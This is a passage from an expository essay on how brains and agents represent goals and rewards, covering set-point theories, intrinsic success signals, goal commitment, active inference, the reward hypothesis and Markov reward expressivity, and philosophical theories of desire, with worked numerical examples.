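| Energy before | Distance before | Energy after | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | 10 | −10 |

The same snack is good, neutral or bad depending on the animal's state. An experimenter who tested only very hungry animals would miss this. Far below the set point, the snack always yields a reward of 10, so the reward would seem to be a property of the food.

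Animals have several needs at once, so the theory combines the gaps:

D = (|s₁ − x₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each s is a set point, each x is the current level, and the exponents n and m determine how the gaps combine. If both exponents are 2, D is the straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water is √(9 + 16) = 5 units from its set points. Suppose it takes four drinks of one unit each. The last column gives the reward it would have received for eating one unit of food instead of taking that drink.

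| Drink | Water shortfall after | Distance after | Reward from the drink | Reward from food instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

Each drink is worth less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, and after the second drink the animal gains more by eating than by drinking again. Both results follow from the distance and need no separate assumptions. Larger exponents can give more weight to the biggest gap. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that with other settings one goal can dominate the others, as the drug does in addiction.

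An animal would gain nothing under this rule by starving itself for the pleasure of eating. If it fell from 100 to 80 and then ate its way back, it would lose 20 and gain 20. If later rewards count for less, it would end up worse off.

Some eating and drinking does not fit the theory. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Results like these helped to discredit the drive-reduction theories of the 1940s, from which this theory descends. Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behaviour, regardless of the set point.

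The mathematics alone does not show that goals are more basic than drives. The set points for energy and water are innate, and circuits in Byrnes's steering subsystem could compute the fall in distance to them and send it to the cortex as a reward signal. The two views differ only for set points that a person has acquired.

### Set points for careers and earnings

Juechems and Summerfield think that people acquire many set points, for instance for their finances, health, professional status and moral worth. They give the example of a student choosing a career. On their account, she first selects a state, such as being a lawyer, and then acts to get closer to it, rather than comparing all her possible futures. To become a lawyer she has to get into law school, so she has to do well in her exams, and this affects whether she goes out with her friends tonight.

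Honeybees, which are much simpler animals, may do something similar. According to one theory of insect navigation, a honeybee stores a snapshot of its home and finds its way back by moving so that what it sees matches the snapshot more and more closely.

Taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed amount and then go home, which is some evidence for acquired set points in people. A driver with a target of 200 would stop after ten hours on a day that paid 20 an hour and after five on a day that paid 40. A driver who wanted to earn the most for her effort would instead work longer on the better-paid day. But people don't usually lose interest in money once they have a certain amount, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that a set point for wealth sounds odd.

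They also describe an experiment that Juechems and colleagues published in 2019. People stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, choosing on each trial between offers of different numbers of the two animals. The zoo's earnings depended on whichever animal it had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned 2. People's choices depended about equally on what was on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, tracked how far a choice restored the balance, independently of the total number of animals. Activity in the neighbouring dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked the size of the imbalance.

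The imaging results show that the brain can compute distance from a balanced state, but they are weak evidence that people seek balance for its own sake. The payment rule made balance the way to earn the most, so a planner who cared only about money would have made similar choices. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the related limitation that both animals were ultimately converted into one currency.

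### Success as a reward in its own right

A better test would separate reaching a goal from how much a person earns by reaching it. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) looked for this separation in how people learn the values of symbols on a screen. They began with existing data, including an experiment by Bavard and colleagues with 800 participants.

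In that experiment, people learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points on 75% of trials and the other gave 10 points on 25%. In other pairs, the probabilities were the same but the reward was 1 point. Later, people chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time. They seemed to have learned which symbol was better in its pair, not just how many points each one gave.

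The established explanation is range adaptation, which holds that people rescale each outcome between the lowest and highest available in its context:

rescaled reward = (outcome − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Molinaro and Collins propose that people mix the points they earn with an internal signal for success. The signal is 1 if they chose the best option available and 0 if they did not:

reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

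The weight ω (omega) determines how much success counts, and it averaged 0.56 in the data from Bavard and colleagues. The goal-based model best described 34% of participants, range adaptation best described 19%, and three other models best described the rest. The two main models did about equally well on other data, with range adaptation doing slightly better in one set of 60 people.

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the two models predict different choices. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. Some choices offered all three symbols of a set. In choices between two symbols, the 50-point symbol of the first set appeared only with the 14-point symbol, and the 50-point symbol of the second set appeared only with the 86-point symbol. The 50-point symbol was therefore the best option in half of its appearances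 in the first set, but never in the second.

Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, because both sets run from 14 to 86. The goal-based model gives them different values. If we write 50 points as 0.5 and set ω to 0.5, choosing the middle symbol yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 when it is the best available. When a better one is available, it yields 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

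In a direct choice between the two middle symbols, people picked the first 76% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they estimated its value at about 56 and the other's at about 39, although both had given a reward of 50. The goal-based model best described 83% of participants, and range adaptation best described 9%. The same pattern appeared in a second sample of 55 people and in a control experiment with 50 more, in which the unavailable symbols stayed visible.

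This is good evidence that people learn from success as well as from points, which still counted for about half of the reward. But the experimenters had encouraged participants to do well, which gave them a reason to choose the best symbol, so the experiment doesn't show how people form goals of their own. It's also possible that people have no separate signal for success and instead record how each outcome ranks among the others, which Molinaro and Collins leave for future work.

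An experiment by McDougle and colleagues, which Molinaro and Collins discuss in both papers, comes closer to creating a reward from nothing. The experimenters told participants that arbitrary images were the goal, and people who had encoded the goal only once could learn from those images as they would from a reward. Reaching such goals activated brain areas similar to those that respond to money or points. An image seen for the first time can't have become rewarding through repeated pairing with food or money, so its value must have come from the instruction. The participants' willingness to follow instructions, though, may itself come from a long history of being rewarded for doing so.

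### Why people stick with a goal

If progress dominates valuation after commitment, people should keep to a chosen goal even when something better turns up. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, reviews evidence that they often do. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned only afterwards what each would require. They tended to keep their choice although they had not yet invested anything in it. The familiar explanation for such persistence, the sunk-cost effect, doesn't account for this result, because it depends on people not wanting to waste what they have already invested.

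Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) studied persistence in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. People advanced towards a goal step by step, and at each step they could continue or give up their progress for a different goal that might bring more reward. Thirty healthy people did the task in a brain scanner, and a separate study tested 26 patients with brain lesions.

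In her doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, Holton (2024) reports that healthy people persisted with a goal for too long. As they approached it, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives, but they still noticed when the goal itself lost value. In a short spatial memory test between decisions, people who were more committed attended more to whatever was relevant to their goal. Sustained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted these differences between people.

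Patients with damage to that region were less likely to persist. Since most people persisted too long, these patients did better at the task than patients with damage elsewhere. They tended to switch at the right times, so their choices were not simply more random. The same region also contributes to comparing the values of options, as *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* describes, but patients who could no longer compare options at all should have done worse.

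The lesion results support the idea of a distinct state of commitment, but they offer weaker support for the claim that the goal creates reward. Holton and colleagues distinguish between two ways a goal could become stable. Commitment could add a bonus to anything that serves the goal, or it could filter out the alternatives so that a person barely considers them. The woman who passes the café might find each step towards the supermarket rewarding, or she might not notice the café. Most of the findings on attention suggest a filter, which leaves the reward function unchanged.

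Some evidence suggests that valuation changes as well. Holton found that the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, lost sensitivity to the value of alternative goals but not to that of the current one. Attention could explain this too, however, since the striatum is unlikely to respond to an option the person has ignored.

Other experiments suggest more strongly that progress itself is rewarding. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, had people choose repeatedly between goals, each of which gave a reward only after they had selected it often enough to reach a target. People considered which goal was likely to succeed, but gave too much weight to the progress they had already made. A model in which progress builds up a goal's value, like momentum, predicted their choices better than the alternatives. But because completing a goal still brought a reward, the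 extra value of progress could be a learned expectation of that reward.

### Goals that people make up

Children often spend half an hour building a tower of blocks and knock it over as soon as they place the last one. They are furious if another child knocks it over first. Children also make tasks harder for fun. In a study that Molinaro and Collins describe, children fetched objects from a room efficiently when that was all they had to do, but added pointless steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when the experimenters asked them to do it playfully.

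Adults do much the same. Holton and colleagues report a study in which people explored a child's bedroom in virtual reality and proposed playful goals, such as throwing a ball into the bin. These goals tended to combine reusable parts. For example, "throw an object into a container" works for a ball and a bin or a block and a drawer.

One way to make this view precise is to treat a goal as a small program that takes a record of what happened and returns a score. For example, a program might give one point each time the player throws a ball from the bed into the bin. A person can produce an endless variety of goals from a limited set of parts by changing the object, adding a condition or joining two programs. Each program is a reward function that the person has written for herself and can discard after the game.

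This would explain how a brain could have rewards for things that never occurred in human evolution, but not why the score matters to anyone. A person can fully understand the rules of a game and have no wish to play, so she must do more than represent the program when she adopts it as a goal.

Holton and colleagues suggest that adopting such goals might help people serve values that are too distant or abstract to guide each action, because a concrete goal can provide immediate rewards. They borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win once the game has started. The goal of scoring helps a footballer decide where to kick the ball, whereas the goal of being healthy and having friends does not. They think concrete goals may explain how people serve values that seem remote from any bodily need, as Saint Simeon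 Stylites did when he lived on a pillar in the desert for 36 years.

### What selects the goal?

All these theories have to explain why people adopt the goals they do. If the student chooses law because it will be rewarding, and reward is progress towards her goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem. They suggest that simple needs give rise to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and that friends and advertising supply others. But they admit they "do not know how goals are computed" and suspect the process is partly arbitrary.

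In their review, Molinaro and Collins treat goal selection as another decision about value. People can judge which goals are worth pursuing from experience or prediction, or they can copy other people. They also tend to choose goals on which they are improving and avoid those that are too easy or impossible. Molinaro and Collins accept that this is circular, because goals also decide what counts as reward, but they think the circularity may be real. Achieving a goal makes it more attractive next time, which could help to explain how interests, habits and addictions develop. This is reasonable for adults, whose earlier successes can influence their present choices, but something else has to start the process in newborn babies, who have no earlier successes.

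O'Reilly and colleagues hold that all goals must ultimately rest on values that evolution built into the brain. Needs make some goals more likely to be selected but do not determine which one is, because selection also depends on opportunities, costs, deadlines and what the person has done recently. A hungry woman is more likely to adopt the goal of eating, but she may decide to finish her paper first. Even if she decides to eat, her hunger does not determine whether she goes to the supermarket or the bakery.

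Their long list of built-in values includes food, water and safety, but also understanding something new, seeing order where there was a mess, impressing others and sharing what one knows. Culture shapes these values further. Such a list makes it much easier to explain why someone might want to become an expert on Byzantine culture, because learning about it would satisfy her curiosity and might impress her colleagues.

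This reply answers the objection, but it means agreeing with Byrnes that goals ultimately come from innate values. Both accounts also allow that experience and other people determine most of the detail. They still differ about what happens during pursuit. For Byrnes, the thought of a goal lasts only while the steering subsystem endorses it. For O'Reilly and colleagues, the active goal takes over much of the valuation until the person reaches it or gives up. Byrnes could narrow the gap by adding an innate drive to make progress on whatever one has set out to do. The drive would be fixed, and the goal would determine what satisfied it, much as a tutor's song determines which notes a young songbird's brain treats as good.

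A long list of innate values also makes the theory harder to test. If people turn out to care about something new, a theorist can always add a value to the list or say that culture has extended an old one. O'Reilly and colleagues see a similar danger in calling anything that drives behaviour a goal, and they hope that explicit computer models will prevent it. Models can make the claims precise, but researchers would still need evidence for each innate value besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Stimulation experiments on rodents provide such evidence for thirst, but O'Reilly and colleagues' evidence for an innate love of order is mainly the experience of being unable to stop tidying a child's Lego.

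## Active inference and the translation of goals into rewards

Byrnes and O'Reilly disagree about whether reward comes before or after a goal, but both include reward in their accounts. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, has no separate reward signal. An agent predicts what it will observe and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2014) treat goals as prior beliefs, which are expectations the agent holds before it gathers any evidence.

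A short calculation can often turn preferences of this kind into rewards, and rewards into preferences. The theory is a real rival to the others only if that translation loses something, or if brains do the calculation one way and not the other.

### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference extends predictive coding, a theory of perception in which the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Active inference adds that an agent can also reduce an error by acting to change the input. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) begin with reflexes. If the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm while the arm is hanging down, the prediction acts as a command, because the mismatch drives the muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

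Hunger is harder to deal with because no muscle can raise blood sugar directly, and a meal may take minutes or hours to change it. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that the brain learns a model connecting sensations it can control, such as having a burger in the mouth, with later changes in the body. A hungry person can then act to produce the sensations of eating, which stand in for the blood sugar they can't control directly. Higher levels of the model cover longer stretches of time and include fridges, shops and restaurants.

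According to active inference, goals come ultimately from the regulation of the body but can operate without it. For example, someone may look for a fancy restaurant when she isn't hungry. Its view of where goals come from is therefore close to that of the other two theories.

Unlike them, it uses one mechanism for both planning and habit. Each level of the model has a precision, which is the confidence the brain places in its predictions or errors, and more precise levels have more influence on behaviour. With practice, the lower levels become so precise that the higher ones can no longer easily override them. Someone who always turns left at a crossing may therefore start to turn left by mistake, then correct herself once the higher levels regain control.

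### Expected free energy

An agent in this theory compares policies, which are possible sequences of actions, by their expected free energy, *G*. The policy with the lowest score is best:

G = expected surprise − expected information gain

The agent's preferences are a probability distribution, *C*, over what it might observe. The surprise of an observation is −ln C(observation), so a strongly preferred observation has low surprise. This is a technical quantity and need not involve feeling surprised. For a given policy, the agent averages surprise over the possible observations, weighted by how likely it forecasts each one to be. The preferences are separate from this forecast. In a famine, a woman may forecast that she will find no food while *C* still strongly favours food.

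Expected information gain is how much the observations would reduce the agent's uncertainty about hidden facts, such as whether a shop is open. The formula subtracts this term, so a policy scores better if the agent would learn something by following it.

Suppose the woman's preferences give food a probability of 0.8 and no food a probability of 0.2. The surprise is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if she gets food and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if she doesn't. The difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. When she compares the expected surprise of two policies, this difference has the same effect as a reward of 1.39 for food and 0 for no food.

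But the information term can change her choice. The table leaves out the effort of walking and adds a corner shop that is open 80% of the time.

| Shop | Chance of food | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Corner shop | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bakery | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The supermarket has the lowest expected surprise, and it would also have the highest expected reward. But she already knows that the supermarket is open, so she would learn nothing by going there, while a trip to the bakery would show her whether it is open. The two trips end up with the same score, and the corner shop scores better than both because its chances of food match her preferences exactly.

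Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) write *G* as risk plus ambiguity in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. For the bakery, risk is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden facts. It is 0 here because the woman finds food exactly when the bakery is open. If the bakery were always open but sold out at random on half of all days, one visit would not help her predict the next. Ambiguity would then be 0.69, and *G* would rise to 0.92.

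It is odd that a hungry person should prefer a shop that is sometimes shut. The oddity comes from the mild preference for food, and it disappears if the preference is strong enough. Da Costa and colleagues translate rewards into preferences with this rule:

C(outcome) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The parameter β (beta) sets how sharply the agent prefers better outcomes. If *C* gives food a probability of 0.99, the supermarket scores 0.01, the corner shop 0.43 and the bakery 1.61, so the supermarket is the best choice, with by far the lowest score. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses the one that keeps the widest range of future states open.

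Even with very sharp preferences, standard active inference is guaranteed to choose the best actions for reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, the agent evaluates an action by also taking into account later courses of action that it wouldn't choose once it saw its new situation. In a newer version, called sophisticated inference, the agent assumes that it will respond to each new situation with its best action. This version matches the ideal reward-maximising planner over any finite number of steps, provided the agent knows how its world works and infers its situation exactly.

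### Dopamine as confidence in a plan

In active inference, dopamine signals expected precision, which here means the agent's confidence that its policy will lead to what it prefers. Precision, written γ in this literature (though it is unrelated to the discount factor), controls how firmly the agent acts on the scores:

probability of a policy ∝ exp(−γG)

If two policies score 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when γ is 1 and 95% of the time when γ is 3. More dopamine should therefore make choices more decisive.

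This seems very different from a reward prediction error, but the two signals often rise and fall together. In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014) update precision by a rule that amounts to this:

precision = α / (1 − expected value)

Here α is the agent's general level of confidence, and expected value is at most 0, the best possible prospect. If α is 8, an agent with an expected value of −1 has a precision of 4. Good news that raises the expected value to 0 doubles the precision to 8, while bad news that lowers the expected value to −3 halves the precision to 2. Dopamine neurons that signalled precision would respond to the good news with a burst and to the bad news with a dip, as they would if they signalled a reward prediction error.

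Pezzulo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, where a cue indicates which arm contains a reward. At first, the simulated dopamine burst occurs at the reward. Once the agent has inferred where the reward is, the burst occurs at the cue, which now determines what the agent should do. Temporal difference learning produces the same shift, as in the example of the light and the juice, so observing it in an animal can't show which theory is right.

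A better test would use information that changes an agent's confidence without changing how much reward it expects. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* describes a simulated agent that could reach its target equally quickly by going up or right. When the agent ruled out going right, its simulated dopamine rose because it had become more certain of what to do. A reward prediction error should be zero here, because the remaining route was just as good. An experimenter could look for this difference in an animal, but the simulation only shows what the theory predicts.

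Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested the theory on people. In each game, a participant could accept an offer of between 9 and 35 pence or wait for one of 80 pence. Waiting was risky because the first offer might be withdrawn, leaving the participant with nothing. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and as a game went on, the high offer became less likely and withdrawal more likely. Participants practised for an hour beforehand, so they had little left to learn about the odds. In the longer games, they waited about five rounds on average when the first offer was low and three when it was higher.

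The researchers analysed the choices of 24 people. An active inference model, which minimised expected free energy, explained 81% of the variation in choices. A model that maximised expected utility explained 78%. The difference was small, but the active inference model did better for 21 of the 24 people. Brain scans showed that activity in the part of the midbrain containing most dopamine neurons followed the active inference model's estimates of precision. In the ventral tegmental area, this held even after the researchers accounted for expected value and the current offer.

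These results support the theory only weakly. The brain scans measured changes in blood flow, not dopamine. The researchers did not include a reward prediction error among the alternatives, reasoning that the task involved no learning. The experiment therefore could not show that precision explains the midbrain activity better than a prediction error would. The effect of changes in precision, which should produce the bursts and dips, was not statistically significant after correction across the whole brain.

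The competing model of choice was also simple, with no term for exploring or keeping options open. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* compares active inference with several reinforcement learning models, using data from 25 people who chose repeatedly between two uncertain options. Active inference again explained their choices better. This is stronger evidence, but it could still mean only that people value information, which a reward-based theory can allow for by adding a bonus for it.

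### The hypothesis that every goal is a reward

Advocates of reinforcement learning have made the opposite translation, from goals into rewards. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver and colleagues went further, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Sutton's hypothesis is about what goals are like, whereas Silver and colleagues set out to explain intelligence. Someone could accept that a goal can be written as a reward and still doubt that pursuing this reward would ever produce language or foresight.

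*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states exactly what Sutton's hypothesis requires. It defines a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. Its proof depends on five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. |
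| Transitivity | If it prefers bread to soup and soup to salad, it prefers bread to salad. |
| Independence | If it prefers bread to soup, it also prefers a coin toss between bread and cake to one between soup and cake. |
| Continuity | If soup ranks between bread and salad, some lottery between bread and salad is exactly as good as soup. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience. |

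The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Preferences satisfy them exactly when some utility function *u* gives every history a number and the agent prefers lotteries with a higher average. A reward then follows easily, because each experience can be credited with the change in utility it brings:

reward = u(history after the experience) − u(history before it)

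If the woman's day was worth 5 before lunch and 7 after it, lunch had a reward of 2. But the same lunch might have a different reward on another day, so whoever computes the reward may need to remember everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this need. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five exactly when they can be expressed by a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest experience:

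u(experience, then the rest) = r(experience) + γ(experience) × u(the rest)

This has the same form as the values in temporal difference learning, except that the discount γ can vary from one experience to another.

Some sensible goals break the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Plan A earns 10 with a score of 0. Plan B earns 20 but has a score of −1, which fails the safety requirement, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and has a score of 1. A coin toss between A and C earns 5 on average, while a toss between B and C earns 10 with an average score of 0, so the company now prefers the toss that includes B. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constraints of this kind do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could fairly answer that the company plainly has a goal,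 and that the notion is too narrow.

### A goal that needs memory

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), gives a simpler case in which the fifth axiom fails. There are two states and two actions, and the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The goal is to choose a different action in each state.

For example, a man eats lunch and dinner every day, and has soup or bread at each. He wants one of each and doesn't mind which comes first. His dinner arrives whatever he had for lunch. Suppose we try to express his goal by giving each food a reward at each meal:

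| Lunch | Dinner | Does it meet the goal? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (3) | Bread (4) | Yes | 7 |
| Bread (1) | Soup (2) | Yes | 3 |
| Soup (3) | Soup (2) | No | 5 |
| Bread (1) | Bread (4) | No | 5 |

The rewards for the two good days add up to 10, and so do the rewards for the two bad days. The totals would be equal for any choice of rewards, because each pair of days contains soup once and bread once at each meal. So the good days can't both have a higher reward than both bad days. Discounting doesn't change this, because it reduces every dinner reward by the same factor.

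The problem disappears if the reward can depend on history. The man could get a reward of 1 at dinner if he eats something different from what he had at lunch, and 0 otherwise. The total reward would then be 1 on both good days and 0 on both bad days. Equivalently, we could keep the reward Markov and include lunch in the state, so that "dinner after soup" and "dinner after bread" become separate states with their own rewards.

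Another solution is to use more than one number for the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) starts from the same counterexample and considers rewards with several dimensions. For instance, we could count soups and breads separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues accept that several numbers can express goals that a single number can't, but point out that these goals violate at least one of their axioms.

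Abel and colleagues found more counterexamples by generating random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments. Nearly every kind of environment they tried had some sets that no Markov reward could express. Another inexpressible goal is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if going north and going east are both optimal everywhere, then switching between them must be optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal strategy.

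These results limit Markov rewards but are much less damaging to the broader idea that goals can be written as rewards. A reward that depends on enough of the past can express any goal that satisfies the first four axioms. But this makes the hypothesis less informative, because much of the goal's structure is then contained in the reward function, as with the man at dinner, whose reward is little more than his goal written as a score.

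### Does active inference only rename reward?

The same objection applies in reverse to active inference. A theorist who wants an agent to seek food can give food a reward of 1.39 or a preference four times as strong as that for no food. Either number needs an explanation, and calling it a belief doesn't provide one. Schwartenbeck and colleagues seem to concede this when they write that active inference "absorbs rewards into prior beliefs".

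Proponents reply that maximising reward is only one part of the theory. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open, and argue that expected free energy accounts for this behaviour without a separate rule. Pezzulo and colleagues similarly say that the value of information and the value of getting what one wants are measured in the same units, so the agent doesn't need an extra parameter for how much reward to give up in order to learn something.

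The shop example gives this reply some support. If food has a positive reward and going without has none, expected reward is highest when food is certain. No choice of reward can make an 80% chance of food better than both a 50% chance and a certainty, yet the woman with mild preferences ranks the corner shop, with its 80% chance, first. Her preferences also break the independence axiom. She is indifferent between the supermarket and the bakery, so the axiom requires her to value a coin toss between them the same as either shop. But she prefers the toss, because it gives her a 75% chance of food and has a risk of only 0.01, compared with 0.22 for each shop.

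However, this difference also disappears if the reward can depend on how probable the outcome was forecast to be. Suppose the reward for each outcome is ln(preferred probability/forecast probability). Food from the bakery then earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and finding it shut earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, for an average of −0.22. Food from the supermarket earns ln(0.8/1) = −0.22. These averages are the scores in the table with the sign reversed, so an agent that maximised this reward would make the same choices. The reward is peculiar, though, because the same loaf is worth more from a shop that might have been shut.

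So the charge is right about the preference for food, which is a reward under another name, but wrong about the theory as a whole. Active inference makes a specific claim about how an agent should balance getting what it wants against learning more. This distinguishes an active inference agent from a plain reward maximiser, but much less clearly from modern reinforcement learning systems, many of which already include bonuses for exploring. Da Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so people's exploration does not by itself show that they want anything besides reward.

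### From a description of goals to a mechanism

The theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* concerns which preferences a reward can describe, and does not imply that anyone with such preferences computes a reward. Suppose a woman keeps a ranked list of three restaurants and always goes to the highest one that is open. We could give the restaurants rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and predict every choice she makes, although she only reads down a list. If she instead imagined an ideal dinner and picked the restaurant that came closest, the same rewards might still predict her choices.

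In some cases the brain could hardly compute the reward given by the proof. Bowling and colleagues note that a history-dependent reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent doesn't have. They also set aside evidence that people often choose irrationally, because they are describing goals and not the behaviour of those who pursue them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't use their axioms to explain how people choose.

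Abel and colleagues make a related distinction using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice knows what she wants done and uses a reward function to convey it to Bob, who learns by maximising reward. Reward here is a language for communicating the task, and Alice may think of the task in quite different terms. Their analysis leaves out how reward affects learning. They suggest that anyone assessing "Reward is enough" should ask whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

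The same caution applies to active inference. The rule that converts rewards into preferences doesn't show that neurons store a probability distribution over meals. Neural recordings are more relevant, and some create difficulties for both the reward and the free-energy descriptions. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes a study that found separate groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex for expected water and for expected information. If the brain puts the two on a single scale, whether reward or free energy, it does not seem to do so in this part of the cortex, although another region could combine them later.

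## Philosophical accounts of what makes a state a goal or a desire

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences. Their definition applies both to a woman reading a list of restaurants and to one imagining an ideal dinner. Philosophers of mind ask what must be true of either woman for her to want dinner at all. They usually write about desire, which is broader than a goal because people can want things they can't influence, such as sunny weather.

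A desire has many typical effects. Someone who wants dinner will probably set out to get food, enjoy the thought of eating, feel disappointed if the shop is shut, and keep thinking about dinner. *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) sorts the main scientifically oriented theories by whether they treat action, pleasure or learning from reward as essential to desire.

### Desire as a disposition to act

On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), another survey by Schroeder, explains why the definition must mention belief. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. The hungry woman is disposed to go to whichever shop she thinks is open, even on an evening when she stays in because her desire to finish her paper is stronger.

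Philosophers have found counterexamples to this version too. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. People also seem to want things that no action could achieve, such as never having been born.

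Defenders can call that last attitude a wish. Some of them answer the tennis player example by saying that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action, and her belief about double faults does not have the function of producing them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't distinguish desires from intentions, which also have that function. Schroeder gives this as his main reason for rejecting the theory.

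### Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

In Daniel Dennett's view, anything has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. This means assuming that it has sensible beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever they make reasonable. The account does not require any particular state in the head. A neighbour who knows that the woman is hungry, that her kitchen is empty and that she distrusts the bakery's opening hours can predict a trip to the supermarket without knowing anything about her brain. A chess player can predict a program's moves by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. Assuming that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to a simpler description.

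The intentional stance explains how people recognise goals in animals whose brains they have never seen. It also explains why people disagree about simple machines, since treating a machine as having goals can be more or less useful for predicting what it does. But the stance works best when we already have a good idea of what the system is after, which is easy with a hungry animal and much harder with an unfamiliar machine. We also can't use it to tell whether reward or a represented outcome produced the behaviour if both would have led to the same actions in every situation.

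### Desire as the reward event

Starting with her 1990 paper *The Reward Event and Motivation*, Carolyn Morillo argued that desires must be something other than dispositions to act, because we use desires to explain why people act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she then claimed that an episode of pleasure is the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and that these releases, together with beliefs, are what start actions. Since starting actions is what desires do, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

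Her theory gives desire and pleasure a single physical basis, but it depends on both claims about dopamine. Rats that have lost their dopamine systems still seem to enjoy sweet tastes, which is hard to explain if the pleasure is the dopamine release. Schroeder holds instead that pleasure is one of the reward system's effects. He also notes that mild depression seems to reduce people's pleasure more than their desires. A critical review of his 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues in reply that the better pleasure theorists were explaining momentary desires. They held that a person acts because the prospect pleases her now, which is compatible with her lasting attachments surviving a period of low mood.

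However, Morillo's theory covers only momentary desires. A sleeping parent still wants her child to be well, even if no pleasant episode is occurring.

### Schroeder's reward theory

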